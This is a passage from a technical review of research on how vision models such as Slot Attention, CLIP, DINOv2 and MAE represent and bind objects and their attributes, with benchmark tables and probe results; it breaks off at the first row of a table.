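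None of the wrong scenes in COAT swaps attributes between two objects. A vector containing only the number of objects with each colour, shape, size and material would form perfect parallelograms, and it would change whenever any attribute of one object changed. COAT therefore measures whether objects contribute independently to the vector, which is part of the third grade of evidence, but it does not measure binding.

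Xie and colleagues trained all their models on CLEVR scenes with coloured backgrounds. The models without slots were a plain autoencoder, a β-TC-VAE (a VAE with an extra penalty for dependence between the numbers in the vector) and MoCo v2, a convolutional network that learns to produce similar vectors for altered versions of the same image. The slot models were Slot Attention and IODINE.

| Representation | COAT by distance | COAT by angle |
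|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 75.47% | 36.28% |
| Autoencoder | Failed the checks | Failed the checks |
| β-TC-VAE | Failed the checks | Failed the checks |
| MoCo v2 | Failed the checks | 14.05% |
| IODINE | 47.52% | 16.33% |
| Slot Attention | 48.55% | 21.53% |
| Slot Attention without duplicate slots | 60.70% | 31.18% |
| Slot Attention without duplicate or invisible slots | 77.07% | 43.12% |

The slot models' low scores on COAT were surprising. Both models separated objects well by the usual measure, which compares the outlines a model assigns to its slots with the true outlines. Slot Attention scored 95.53% and IODINE 92.21%. In theory, a slot model should also do well on COAT, because if an empty slot always contains the same vector, adding a blue cube changes one empty slot by the same amount in any scene.

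Slot Attention often gave one object two slots. It also had "invisible" slots, whose numbers varied without affecting the image the decoder drew. Neither fault affects the outlines much, but both disturb the vector arithmetic. Xie and colleagues had to use the decoder to find the invisible slots. With those slots removed, Slot Attention scored only 1.6 points above raw pixels, and on scenes without occlusion it scored 83.84%, compared with 97.18% for the pixels. IODINE's empty slots were consistent, but it mixed some of the background into every slot.

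The training data also affected the results. When Xie and colleagues trained on cluttered scenes whose objects shared a colour and material, the cleaned-up Slot Attention's score fell from 77.07% to 64.82%.

### Absent objects or objects that do not add up

Slot Attention's first score shows that a model can represent objects and still do badly on COAT. The same could be true of the autoencoders. Suppose a network stores the number of cubes, n, as n². Adding a cube to an empty scene changes this number by 1, and adding a cube to a scene that already has one changes it by 3. Because these changes differ, the parallelogram fails, even though the count can be recovered exactly. COAT gives a perfect score to any invertible linear mixture of a list of object attributes, as Xie and colleagues confirmed, but a nonlinear mixture can fail even if it preserves all the information.

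Xie and colleagues also tried a measure that does not assume the vectors combine by addition. They trained a transformer to learn how the vectors combine and measured its error. VAEs with different penalty strengths had errors between 2.15 and 2.75, about the same as Slot Attention's 2.37 after clean-up. Slot Attention had an error of 5.79 before the clean-up, and the plain autoencoder had 10.32.

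This suggests that the VAEs encode the added objects in a regular but nonlinear way. The evidence is weak, because the measure doesn't include incorrect scenes to rule out shortcuts and doesn't correct for how spread out the vectors are. A network that gave every image the same vector would have zero error, and a VAE's training penalty pushes its vectors closer together.

Pictures decoded from z_B − z_A + z_C support the same conclusion. The plain autoencoder's pictures looked much like the faulty pixel arithmetic, while the VAEs produced more natural scenes. Dittadi and colleagues' probes had also recovered colour and size from other VAEs trained on CLEVR. Most likely, the VAEs keep a good deal of object information but do not store it as a sum over objects.

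### Colours and shapes in CLIP's image vector

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that does the same for text. Training on captioned images from the web makes the vectors of an image and its caption similar. Earlier studies had found that CLIP often behaves like a bag of words, recognising the concepts in a scene but not which of them go together.

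Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, asked whether information about which attributes belong to which object is missing from CLIP's vectors or only lost when CLIP compares them. They first reproduced CLIP's failure to match attributes to objects, using rendered scenes with two objects. CLIP had to choose between a correct caption, such as "yellow sphere and red cube", and one with the colours swapped, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. CLIP was right 56% of the time on CLEVR and 50% on PUG:SPARE, a set of photorealistic scenes with two coloured animals.

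They then trained linear probes on the image vectors alone. Each probe predicted the colour of one kind of object, such as a cube, whatever the other object was. The probes were 96% accurate on CLEVR and 95% on PUG:SPARE. Similar probes on caption vectors were 100% accurate on both.

Koishigarina and colleagues compare these scores with a random guess among the eight colours, but a fairer baseline for binding is higher. A probe that can detect which two colours are present, but not which object has which, can guess one of the two. The two colours match in an eighth of their CLEVR scenes, so this guess is right in 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2 = 56% of cases. They tested a similar baseline by training new encoders only to recognise the colours in a scene. Probes on these encoders scored 66% for images and 85% for text. CLIP's 96% for images is far above both figures, but the text score shows that an encoder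 can keep a lot of binding information even when its training objective does not require it.

If both vectors contain the information, a small adjustment should be enough to make caption matching work. Koishigarina and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and multiplied its text vectors by a single matrix, trained using captions with swapped attributes. Accuracy at choosing the right caption rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE. The gains were smaller on photographs. A smaller version of CLIP improved from 62% to 74% on a test that swaps parts of captions, but the adjustment reduced its accuracy at naming the object in ImageNet photographs from 56% to 46%.

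For scenes with two objects, CLIP's image vector therefore reaches the second grade, and the probes recover binding as well as a list of features. It falls short of the fourth grade, because CLIP hardly uses the information in its own task of matching images with captions. Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that training does little to encourage this use, as recognising the concepts is usually enough to find the right caption.

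### Subtracting one object and adding another

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) connected CLIP with COAT in a follow-up from the same group, *How can embedding models bind concepts?* They estimated a vector for each object by averaging CLIP's vectors over all the scenes that contain it. Adding the vectors of two objects accounted for 78% of the variance between CLEVR scenes. For DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained on images without captions, the figure was 85%.

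Most of this could still come from a tally of features. On PUG:SPARE, when the estimates also accounted for each object's position, sums of feature vectors explained 71% of the variance in CLIP's image vectors, and sums of object vectors explained 84%. Only the extra 13 percentage points can distinguish a red cube and a blue sphere from a blue cube and a red sphere.

Uselis and colleagues then edited the vectors. To turn a red cube blue, they subtracted the vector for "red cube" and added the one for "blue cube". On CLEVR, the edited CLIP vector was almost always closest to that of a real scene with the intended objects when the two original objects had no colour or shape in common. When the objects shared a colour or shape, the success rate fell to 38%. Probes on these harder edits still detected the intended objects 77% of the time, so the edit often moved the vector in the right direction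 but not far enough to make a scene with the intended objects its closest match.

This intervention changes only the vector. Uselis and colleagues measured its effect with probes and nearest neighbours, not through CLIP's later behaviour, so it is stronger evidence that the vector separates objects than that CLIP uses this separation. The separation also looks incomplete, because the edits work badly for objects that share an attribute. The study does not include COAT's pixel baseline or its wrong scenes, so its percentages are not comparable with COAT scores.

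The object probe that Uselis and colleagues used is right about a scene only if it ranks both objects present above every absent combination. On PUG:SPARE, it was right for 88% of scenes with CLIP and 71% with an untrained image encoder, which had random weights. Subtracting the object vectors reduced both scores to almost zero. Much of the additive structure may therefore come from the architecture and the simple scenes, and training may make it more precise.

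### Combinations that never occurred in training

Each of the successful CLIP probes had seen its object in every colour during training. Koishigarina and colleagues held out pairs of objects, so "brown cube and blue sphere" might appear in training while "brown cube and red cylinder" did not. An earlier study by Martha Lewis and colleagues used a stricter split, with no brown cubes in the training scenes, and the adjusted version of CLIP was right 1.29% of the time. When Koishigarina and colleagues reshuffled the same dataset so that every combination appeared in training, accuracy rose to 94.3%.

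Uselis and colleagues found a likely reason. They trained small networks to predict CLIP's image vector from a list of the colours and shapes in the scene, then tested them on held-out combinations. Probes on the predicted vectors identified features correctly 97% of the time but objects only 17%. For DINOv2, the figures were 100% and 10%. A green cylinder's vector seems to depend on details specific to green cylinders, which a network cannot predict from other green objects and other cylinders. By the standard of Greff and colleagues, such a representation lacks a common format.

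A single vector can keep objects apart. Uselis and colleagues trained their own pairs of encoders on synthetic scenes with up to two objects. With 400 possible objects, the encoders had to be trained on about half of them before they could recognise the rest reliably. With 125,000, accuracy on unseen objects rose from below chance when 30% of the objects were used in training to nearly perfect when 40% were. Most of these encoders received scenes as lists of symbols, but versions trained on pixels gave similar results.

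The vectors from the encoders that generalised fit a formula combining sums and products of features, like the multiplication in the example above. The same formula recovered almost no unseen objects from CLIP or DINOv2. But the training objective for the new encoders directly rewarded finding whole objects, and the wrong answers included objects with swapped attributes. Their success shows that a network can learn a general rule for binding when its training rewards binding directly, not that ordinary training on photographs produces such a rule.

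### Binding in crowded scenes

When Koishigarina and colleagues increased the number of objects in CLEVR scenes from two to ten, the accuracy of probes on CLIP's image vector fell from about 90% to about 60%. Part of the drop comes from stricter scoring, because when a scene contained several cubes, a probe had to identify the colour of every one.

Koishigarina and colleagues also tested whether a probe could detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. Accuracy stayed above 80% with up to 35 objects, while probes on an untrained encoder did no better than chance. They take this as further evidence of binding. However, exact counts of red objects and cubes would also be enough, because the two counts are equal unless the red sphere adds one to the red objects.

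Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured binding in a way that separates it from knowledge of the features. Let F list which features are present in a scene, O list which combinations are present, and Z be the representation. The binding information beyond the features is

I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

Huang and colleagues trained probes on DINOv2's summary vector, which describes the whole image, and on its patch vectors. Each scene contained 18 flat objects, drawn from 64 combinations of eight colours and eight shapes. Every scene had six colours and six shapes, so most objects shared features with several others. Knowing which colours and shapes were present still left about 33 bits of uncertainty about which combinations appeared.

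| Probe | Binding information beyond the features | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, on the summary vector | 0.3 bits | 0.8% |
| Quadratic, on the summary vector | 12.5 bits | 37.9% |
| Deep network, on the summary vector | 13.9 bits | 42.4% |
| Attention, on all patch vectors | 31.0 bits | 94.1% |

The linear probe's result is hard to reconcile with the image vector being a sum of object vectors. If each of the 64 combinations added its own independent vector, a linear probe could detect every combination present. DINOv2's vectors for two-object scenes are close to such a sum, so either the pattern breaks down in crowded scenes or the parts specific to each combination become too small for a linear probe to detect.

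A quadratic probe can multiply entries of the vector together. Huang and colleagues found that it worked nearly as well when all red objects shared one set of weights and all squares shared another. They held out whole scenes and sets of features, not individual combinations, so their probes had seen every combination in training. Their result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that DINOv2's vectors for new combinations are unpredictable.

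Occlusion also reduced binding. In CLEVR scenes seen from a low camera, where objects hide each other more, probes recovered 45.0% of the binding information from DINOv2, compared with 58.7% from a high camera. These probes used the summary vector joined to the average of the patch vectors. With the same representation, Huang and colleagues recovered between 40% and 47% from DINOv2 and CLIP on photographs with hand-labelled objects and attributes, so binding information is partly lost in photographs too.

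In the 18-object scenes, DINOv2's patch vectors kept nearly all of the binding information. For each object present, the attention probe almost always relied most on a patch that the object covered. But more than half of the binding information did not reach the summary vector, at least in a form that any of the probes could recover.

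## A transformer autoencoder trained to limit interaction between objects

An autoencoder can reconstruct its images perfectly and still mix objects together. Suppose z₁ describes one object in a scene, z₂ describes another, and a decoder draws the image from (z₁, z₂). A second autoencoder could instead store

a = z₁ + z₂ and b = z₁ − z₂

As in the tensor product example, z₁ = (a + b)/2 and z₂ = (a − b)/2, so the decoder of the autoencoder that mixes the objects can draw exactly the same image. Both autoencoders have the same reconstruction error on every image, so training on reconstruction does not favor the one that separates the objects. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability, because the data do not determine which model is right.

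The two codes differ only in separation, the third grade of evidence. In the mixed code, repainting one object changes both a and b.

The distribution of the numbers doesn't reveal the mixing either. If z₁ and z₂ are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, so do (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). Any two or more independent factors can be mixed in infinitely many ways so that every new number depends on every old one, while the distributions of the code and the images stay the same. A method that learns only from images therefore needs assumptions about both the model and the data to recover the original factors.

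Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. Random starting weights and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels. They accept that real images may have structure that models could exploit with a suitable assumption. In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) propose one such structure and build a model around it.

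### Interaction within and between objects

The training method is based on the principle that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. For example, the front half of a car cannot move without the back half, but the car can move without changing the street around it. Different objects can still interact, as when a metal cube reflects a cylinder, but the reflection does not change the structure of either object.

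Brady and colleagues treat an image as the output of a function f, the generator, applied to a list of numbers z that describes the scene. The list is divided into slots, one for each concept. Let zᵢ and zⱼ be numbers from different slots, and let f_l be the value of pixel l.

The two slots have no interaction if, for every pixel,

(∂f_l/∂zᵢ)(∂f_l/∂zⱼ) = 0

An image of a red square and a blue disc on a black background meets this condition if the shapes do not overlap. Changing one shape's colour affects only that shape's pixels, so no pixel depends on both colours.

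The slots have at most first-order interaction if

∂²f_l/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ = 0

Both objects can now affect the same pixel, but neither can alter the other's effect. For example, if two lamps with brightness z₁ and z₂ light the same patch of wall, a pixel there might have the value 0.2z₁ + 0.3z₂. Turning up the first lamp by one unit adds 0.2 to the pixel's value, however bright the second lamp is.

A reflection can be more complex. If z₁ is the brightness of a cylinder and z₂ is how reflective the cube beside it is, a pixel in the reflection might have the value z₁z₂. The cross derivative of z₁z₂ is 1, so this is a second-order interaction. The definitions continue in the same way for higher orders.

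Interaction asymmetry holds if, for some order n, different slots have at most nth-order interaction, and splitting any slot in two always gives parts with an interaction of order n + 1.

The mixed code shows why both conditions matter. Limiting the interaction between slots rules out mixing only if each object's own effect on the image is complex enough. If a pixel has the value z₁, it equals (a + b)/2 in the mixed code. The cross derivative is zero, so a model limited to first-order interaction could use either code. If the pixel instead has the value z₁², it equals (a + b)²/4 in the mixed code. The cross derivative is then ½, so the limit rules out the mixed code.

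### What the theorems prove

The first theorem gives conditions under which a model must put each concept in its own slot. The true generator must be smooth and invertible, so that each image corresponds to exactly one description, and must satisfy interaction asymmetry even after a linear change of coordinates within a slot. The training scenes must form a connected region that meets some further technical conditions on its shape. If a model is also smooth and invertible on those scenes, and its slots have at most nth-order interaction, each of its slots contains exactly one concept. The model's slots may be in a different order from the true generator's and may encode the concepts with different numbers.

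The theorem also requires an assumption called sufficient independence, which rules out coincidences between objects. Suppose an image has three pixels with the values z₁, z₂ and z₁² + z₂². In the mixed code, these become (a + b)/2, (a − b)/2 and (a² + b²)/2. All the cross derivatives are zero, so the mixed code passes, but only because the two objects have identical curved effects on the third pixel, which sufficient independence excludes.

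The second theorem is about combinations that never occurred in training. If a model separates the concepts on the training scenes, and both the model and the true generator are invertible with at most nth-order interaction everywhere, then the model also separates them in every new combination of familiar concepts. The reason is easiest to see for first-order interaction, where an image is a sum of one function per slot, f(u, v) = f₁(u) + f₂(v). Three familiar scenes then determine a fourth:

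f(u, v′) = f(u, v) + f(u′, v′) − f(u′, v)

This is the same parallelogram that COAT tests for, but in the pixels rather than the representation. Brady and colleagues prove both theorems for n up to 2 and conjecture that they hold for higher orders. With second-order interaction, the image can also include products of numbers from different slots.

Invertibility is a demanding assumption for scenes with several objects. If one object completely hides another, many descriptions produce the same image. Swapping two identical objects also changes the description without changing the image. *Object-centric architectures enable efficient causal representation learning* (2023) measured the effect of such ambiguity on a ResNet, a standard convolutional network. The network's score for recovering the properties of balls was close to 1 when the balls' colours removed the ambiguity, but at most 1/k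 with k balls in random colours. When Slot Attention separated the balls first, the score was again close to 1.

### The transformer and its attention penalty

Computing high-order derivatives for every pixel would be far too slow, so Brady and colleagues approximate the theory with a transformer. The encoder processes the image with a convolutional network and then a five-layer transformer, which outputs a fixed number of slots. For each pixel, the decoder makes a query from the pixel's coordinates and compares it with a key computed from each slot. A softmax turns these comparisons into attention weights that add up to 1. The decoder then computes the pixel from the weighted sum of the slots' contents.

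Slots can interact in this decoder only through attention. If A_{l,k} is the weight that pixel l gives to slot k, the penalty is

Σ_l Σ_{j<k} A_{l,j}A_{l,k}

The penalty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for a pixel that divides its attention equally between two slots, 0.09 for weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and zero when all the weight is on one slot. Brady and colleagues show that a pixel does not depend on a slot with zero weight. The penalty therefore discourages all interaction, which is stricter than the theory requires, but the decoder can still use two slots where this improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty.

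Training minimises the reconstruction error plus 0.05 times the attention penalty and 0.05 times the usual VAE penalty on stored information. The VAE penalty approximates the theory's requirement that the model use no more numbers than it needs. Without it, the model could store the same object in two slots without increasing the loss.

### Results on Sprites and CLEVR6

Brady and colleagues trained and tested the model on two sets of rendered scenes. Each Sprites scene has two to four flat objects that rarely overlap, on a black background. CLEVR6 consists of CLEVR scenes that have two to six objects, along with the objects' shadows and reflections.

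The paper's two measures, J-ARI and JIS, both use the derivatives of the decoder, which show how a small change in a slot would affect each pixel. J-ARI assigns each pixel to the slot that affects it most and compares the resulting regions with the objects' true outlines. JIS measures how much a single slot dominates each pixel, and is 100% if no pixel responds to more than one slot. The scores below are averages over three training runs.

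| Encoder and decoder | Sprites J-ARI | Sprites JIS | CLEVR6 J-ARI | CLEVR6 JIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention, broadcast decoder | 89.2% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Slot Attention, transformer decoder | 90.1% | 73.6% | 95.4% | 63.1% |
| Transformers, no penalties | 80.5% | 57.0% | 92.7% | 54.8% |
| Transformers, attention penalty only | 82.8% | 73.8% | 79.2% | 51.6% |
| Transformers, VAE penalty only | 92.6% | 92.8% | 96.6% | 80.3% |
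| Transformers, both penalties | 93.6% | 95.0% | 96.5% | 83.8% |

With both penalties, the transformer did better than either Slot Attention model on Sprites. On CLEVR6, it did better than Slot Attention with a transformer decoder but worse than Slot Attention with a broadcast decoder, especially on JIS.

The broadcast decoder achieves a high JIS on CLEVR6 by drawing each slot separately and combining the results at the end, but this prevents it from modelling one object's reflection in another. The penalised transformer does draw the reflections. Because reflections are interactions between objects, the best possible JIS on CLEVR6 is below 100%, by an unknown amount. It is therefore unclear how much of the transformer's shortfall comes from real reflections and how much from poor separation.

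Most of the improvement came from the VAE penalty. On Sprites, the VAE penalty alone raised JIS by 35.8 points, and the VAE and attention penalties together raised it by 38.0. On CLEVR6, the figures were 25.5 and 29.0. Adding the attention penalty to the VAE penalty made almost no difference to J-ARI on CLEVR6. The attention penalty alone made J-ARI worse there, though the three runs varied a lot. Brady and colleagues found that VAE training lowered the attention penalty even when they did not train on it directly, which may explain why adding it had little effect.

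These results meet the third grade for whole objects, because changing one slot mostly affects one object's pixels. They also partly support the fourth grade, use by the model, because the decoder draws each object from its slot. The measures do not show whether changing an object's encoded colour makes the decoder draw it in the new colour, or whether colour and shape occupy different parts of a slot.

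### What is still built in

The transformer is a slot model by the definition used in these comparisons, because its designers divided the latent code into groups of equal size, although it has no Slot Attention and does not decode each slot separately. It has five slots of 32 numbers on Sprites and seven slots of 64 on CLEVR6, in each case one more slot than the largest number of objects in an image. Training determines only what goes into each slot. The attention penalty could not be defined without the slots.

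Like other slot models, this one applies the same weights to every slot. Even without the penalty, the softmax makes the slots compete for each pixel, since more attention to one slot means less for the others.

The models were trained without labels, but Brady and colleagues used labels to select them. They chose the models with the highest combined J-ARI and JIS on a validation set, and computing J-ARI requires the objects' true outlines. This use of labels matters because Locatello and colleagues had found that good models were hard to identify without them.

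The theory is similarly limited because it starts from a division into slots and assumes that the model's slots are the same sizes as the true ones. The VAE penalty limits the total information but doesn't control how it is divided among slots, so a model could in principle put several objects into one large slot, though this did not happen in the experiments.

### Encoders and decoders on new combinations

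Even with a good decoder, a model can fail on new combinations if its encoder doesn't find the right slots for images unlike those in training. A follow-up paper, *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025), compares two ways of finding the slots. A generative method inverts a learned decoder, while a non-generative method uses an encoder that maps the image directly to slots.

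The paper argues that the right constraint is much easier to impose on a decoder than on an encoder. For first-order interaction, a decoder's cross derivatives between slots should be zero, whatever the data. An encoder has no such general rule. When an image has many more pixels than the scene has latent variables, the first and second derivatives of a correct encoder at a given image can take almost any values. They follow a pattern only along the directions in which real images vary, and those directions are unknown for unseen combinations.

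The experiments used photorealistic rendered scenes from PUG, with animals of 32 kinds on 10 backgrounds. Brady and colleagues held out combinations of animal and background, animal and texture, or two animals. They trained vision transformers with three slots from scratch, and counted an image as correct only if a linear readout named both animals and the background correctly. All the models scored at least 99.8% on familiar combinations. On held-out combinations the encoders did much worse in two of the three tests:

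| Held-out combination | Slot Attention, trained on labels | Transformer, trained on labels | Transformer, trained as a VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | 0.002% | 0.008% | 7.9% |
| Animal and texture | 53.2% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Two animals | 98.0% | 95.9% | 99.9% |

The two animals in the test never overlapped, so the test was close to the case of no interaction, where correct encoders have a simpler structure.

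Brady and colleagues then used the VAE's decoder in two ways. In replay, they shuffled slots from different training images, decoded the results and trained the encoder to recover the slots. In search, they started from the encoder's output for a test image and adjusted the slots until the decoder reproduced the image. Replay raised accuracy on new animal–background combinations from 7.9% to 83.4%, and search raised it further. Replay was not possible for textures, because each slot held a whole animal and there was no simple way to combine it with a new texture. Search helped with textures, but it also rewarded slots that the readout could classify confidently, so the gain may not come entirely from inverting the decoder.

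Removing the attention penalty and allowing more interaction within the decoder reduced accuracy after replay from 83.4% to 78.5%, though both decoders had slots. As on Sprites and CLEVR6, the penalty helped a little but was not essential.

One comparison included a model without slots, a convolutional autoencoder with a single vector as large as all the slots combined. Before search, it was about as accurate as the transformer with slots on new animal–background combinations, but search helped the transformer significantly more. This suggests that slots in the decoder are useful, but the two models also differed in architecture, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the slots.

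Encoders that started from DINOv2 or other models pretrained on very large image collections also handled new combinations well, without replay or search. Brady and colleagues conclude that more data can make up for missing constraints. They could not measure the effect of data alone, because the pretrained encoders also differed in architecture and training objective. Web photographs may also show some of the held-out combinations, such as penguins away from snow, which would make the test easier.

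### Whether the penalty imposes objects or finds them

A sceptic could argue that Brady and colleagues built objects into the model. They split the code into slots and penalised the model when a pixel depended on more than one slot. Such a model will tend to divide any image into regions, and in simple rendered scenes the obvious regions are objects.

The attention penalty does not specify how to divide the image, however. A model that gave the left half of the image to one slot and the right half to another would have an attention penalty of zero. But if a cube lay across the boundary, both slots would have to store its colour and shape, which would increase the VAE penalty. Dividing the scene into whole objects lets the slots store less information because an object's parts are closely related. On this view, the penalties rely on a fact about scenes that any learner under pressure to store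 less could use.

The scores give some support to this second reading. The VAE penalty, which does not refer to slots or interaction, accounted for most of the improvement, while the attention penalty did not reliably produce object representations by itself. The pressure to compress is also much more general than a rule about pixels and slots, so it is more plausible that other learners share it.

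But the model in which compression worked already had slots. Shared weights may also explain why the model did not put two objects in one slot, since a decoder that learns to draw one object at a time can reuse what it learns for every slot. The plain VAEs that Dittadi and colleagues tested had a similar penalty on stored information but no slots, and their object information was harder to extract.

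The theorems show that if scenes have interaction asymmetry, all models that meet the conditions must converge on the same way of dividing them. This is stronger than Wentworth and Lorell's result, which does not guarantee that either learner keeps objects separate. But the conditions require a model to limit interaction between slots, and the theorems do not show that ordinary training leads to this.

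In Sprites, CLEVR6 and PUG, the things that look like separate objects can also vary separately, so success on these datasets could come from limiting interaction or from looking for separate regions. A more revealing test would use scenes where interaction and appearance suggest different ways to divide the scene into objects. For example, two blocks could stand apart but always move, turn and change colour together. Under the theory, they are one concept because a single set of numbers describes both. A model that only looks for separate regions would be more likely to give each block its own slot.

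## Vision transformers and the test of whether two patches share an object

When a car covers forty patches, a vision transformer can represent it as one object only through some relation between the forty patch vectors. Huang and colleagues found that DINOv2's patch vectors kept nearly all of the binding information in crowded scenes of flat shapes. With photographs, researchers have tested something more basic, whether a probe can tell from two patch vectors that both patches lie on the same object. The result depends heavily on how the transformer was trained.

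### What each transformer learns to do

DINOv2 learns by comparing crops of the same image. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, train a student network to match a teacher network. The two networks receive different crops, and each outputs scores for a set of learned categories. A softmax gives the probabilities p_t for the teacher and p_s for the student, and training the student reduces

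L = −Σ p_t log p_s

Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to two categories. The loss is 0.59 if the student's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and it reaches its minimum of 0.50 when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights.

A second loss applies the same formula to single patches. The student receives an image with some patches masked and is trained to match the teacher's output for those patches, which the teacher computes from the unmasked image. A third term keeps the vectors of different images spread out. DINOv2 uses no labels or captions.

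CLIP learns to match images with their captions. A supervised transformer learns to predict the category of each photograph in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and the category is usually that of the main object.

A masked autoencoder, or MAE, learns to fill in missing parts of a picture. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) remove a random 75% of the patches. The encoder processes the remaining quarter, and a small decoder predicts the pixels of the missing patches, with mean squared error on those pixels as the loss. They remove so many patches because a network could fill small gaps by extending the surrounding colours and lines. Knowing which visible patches belong to a car ought to help the network fill in its missing door, so one might expect an MAE to represent objects well.

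### Probes for pairs of patches

In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) froze several transformers and trained probes on pairs of patch vectors, x and y. Each probe outputs the probability that the two patches share an object. In the formulas below, σ turns any number into a probability, which is above 0.5 when the number is positive.

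| Probe | Formula |
|---|---|
| Linear | σ(w·x + w·y + b) |
| Diagonal quadratic | σ(Σᵢ wᵢxᵢyᵢ + b) |
| Full quadratic | σ(xᵀWy + b), with W symmetric |
| Object class | Σ_k p_k q_k, where p = softmax(Cx + c) and q = softmax(Cy + c) |

The linear probe cannot do the task properly, whatever the vectors contain. Take two patches x₁ and x₂ on a car and two patches y₁ and y₂ on a tree, and write s for the number inside σ. Then

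s(x₁, x₂) + s(y₁, y₂) = s(x₁, y₁) + s(x₂, y₂)

because both sides add up the same four terms. If the probe correctly gives positive numbers to the car pair and the tree pair, at least one of the mixed pairs must also get a positive number. A linear probe can still learn that some kinds of patch, such as sky, tend to share an object with many others.

The quadratic probes multiply entries of one vector by entries of the other, so they can detect agreement between the two. The diagonal version multiplies each entry only by its counterpart, while the full version can multiply any entry by any other. Attention has a similar form, since the weight one patch gives another depends on a product of their vectors. If a quadratic probe can detect whether two patches share an object, the next attention layer could in principle use that information.

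The class probe first predicts the class of each patch. If it gives each of two patches a 90% probability of "car" and a 10% probability of "road", its output is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, whether the patches lie on one car or on two. A related probe predicts which of up to ten numbered objects in the image each patch belongs to, then compares the predictions.

On DINOv2-Large, the full quadratic probe did better than all the others from the middle layers onward. It beat the class probe, which suggests that the vectors contain more than the kind of object each patch belongs to. It also beat the diagonal probe, which suggests that the information is spread across many entries of each vector.

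### Accuracy on photographs

The photographs came from ADE20K, a collection in which people have outlined and named the objects. DINOv2 divides each one into 37 × 37 = 1,369 patches, and Li and colleagues trained the pairwise probes on 64 randomly chosen patches per image at a time. Most pairs lie on different objects, so always predicting "different" is right for 72.6% of pairs and wrong for 27.4%. The table gives the quadratic probe's accuracy at each model's best layer and that layer's depth on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows what share of the 27.4% error the probe removes.

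| Model | Depth of best layer | Accuracy there | Share of baseline errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 0.78 | 90.2% | 64% |
| DINOv2-Giant | 0.77 | 88.8% | 59% |
| DINOv2-Base | 0.82 | 87.5% | 54% |
| DINOv2-Small | 1.00 | 86.7% | 51% |
| Supervised, large | 0.39 | 84.2% | 42% |
| CLIP, large | 0.65 | 82.9% | 38% |
| MAE, large | 0.13 | 76.3% | 14% |

MAE's score is even weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues also tested a baseline that applies a single learned threshold to the distance between two patches, which they describe as a distance between patch embeddings. It scored 77.16%, slightly more than MAE's best layer.

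A full quadratic probe on vectors of 1,024 numbers has more than 500,000 free weights, and Li and colleagues did not test how much it could memorise by training it on scrambled labels. But the same probe largely failed on MAE's vectors, which are the same length as DINOv2-Large's, so the probe's capacity alone cannot explain its success on DINOv2-Large. MAE also divides images into patches and uses attention, so these features alone do not produce the signal either. On photographs, information about which patches share an object reaches the second grade, easily decodable, in DINOv2, CLIP and the supervised model.

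The differences between the successful models are harder to interpret. DINOv2 processed each photograph whole. To give CLIP the same grid of patches, Li and colleagues enlarged the photographs and cut them into regions of 224 × 224 pixels, which CLIP processed one at a time. Patches in different regions could not exchange information through attention, which may have lowered CLIP's score.

Li and colleagues' quadratic probe also did better than simpler measures of similarity between patches, for which they trained only a constant. However, their formulas for these measures contain a minus sign, which would make similar patches less likely to count as one object. Unless the sign is a misprint, the comparison unfairly favors the probe.

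### Two identical cars

A network could do well on ADE20K just by recognising kinds of object, since two random patches on different objects usually belong to different kinds. Li and colleagues therefore built a test image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat, and applied the trained probe at every layer of DINOv2-Large. In the early layers, the probe grouped patches that looked alike. In the middle layers, it mostly grouped patches of the same car, and in the late layers it grouped all the cars together.

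Only position can distinguish two exact copies. A transformer adds a location vector to each patch at the input. If two patches had the same pixels and location vector, they would produce the same queries, keys and values, and attention would give them the same output. Li and colleagues confirmed that the network gradually discards position information. A linear probe for a patch's coordinates became markedly less accurate at layer 21 of 24, roughly where the two cars became hard to tell apart.

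The test does not show that the network represents each car as an individual, because a network that only linked nearby patches would also separate two cars parked apart. In another image, with four copies of the car, Li and colleagues subtracted the vectors of one car from the corresponding vectors of the other three. The differences formed three distinct clusters, one for each car, but a fixed offset for each location would produce the same clusters.

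A simpler image with two cars and a boat also shows a trade-off. Before layer 12, the probe reliably gave low scores to pairs of patches from different cars, but its scores for pairs within one car were often near 0.5. As the scores within each car rose, the scores between the cars rose too. These examples are single constructed images, so they don't show how often this happens.

### Disturbing the same-object signal

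If the network uses information about shared objects, disturbing that information should affect its behavior. Li and colleagues used the trained probe's matrix to pick out the part of each patch vector that the probe relies on, which they call the binding vector. At layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, they shuffled these vectors between the patches of an image. In a second experiment, they used the true object outlines to move each patch's binding vector towards the average for its object.

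They measured the effect on two tasks, using newly trained linear readouts. Semantic segmentation labels each patch with a kind of object, and instance segmentation also separates objects of the same kind. The scores are the overlap between predicted and true regions as a percentage of their combined area. They also measured DINOv2's loss for matching crops.

| Change to the binding vectors | Semantic segmentation | Instance segmentation | Crop-matching loss |
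|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14% | 35.14% | 0.6182 |
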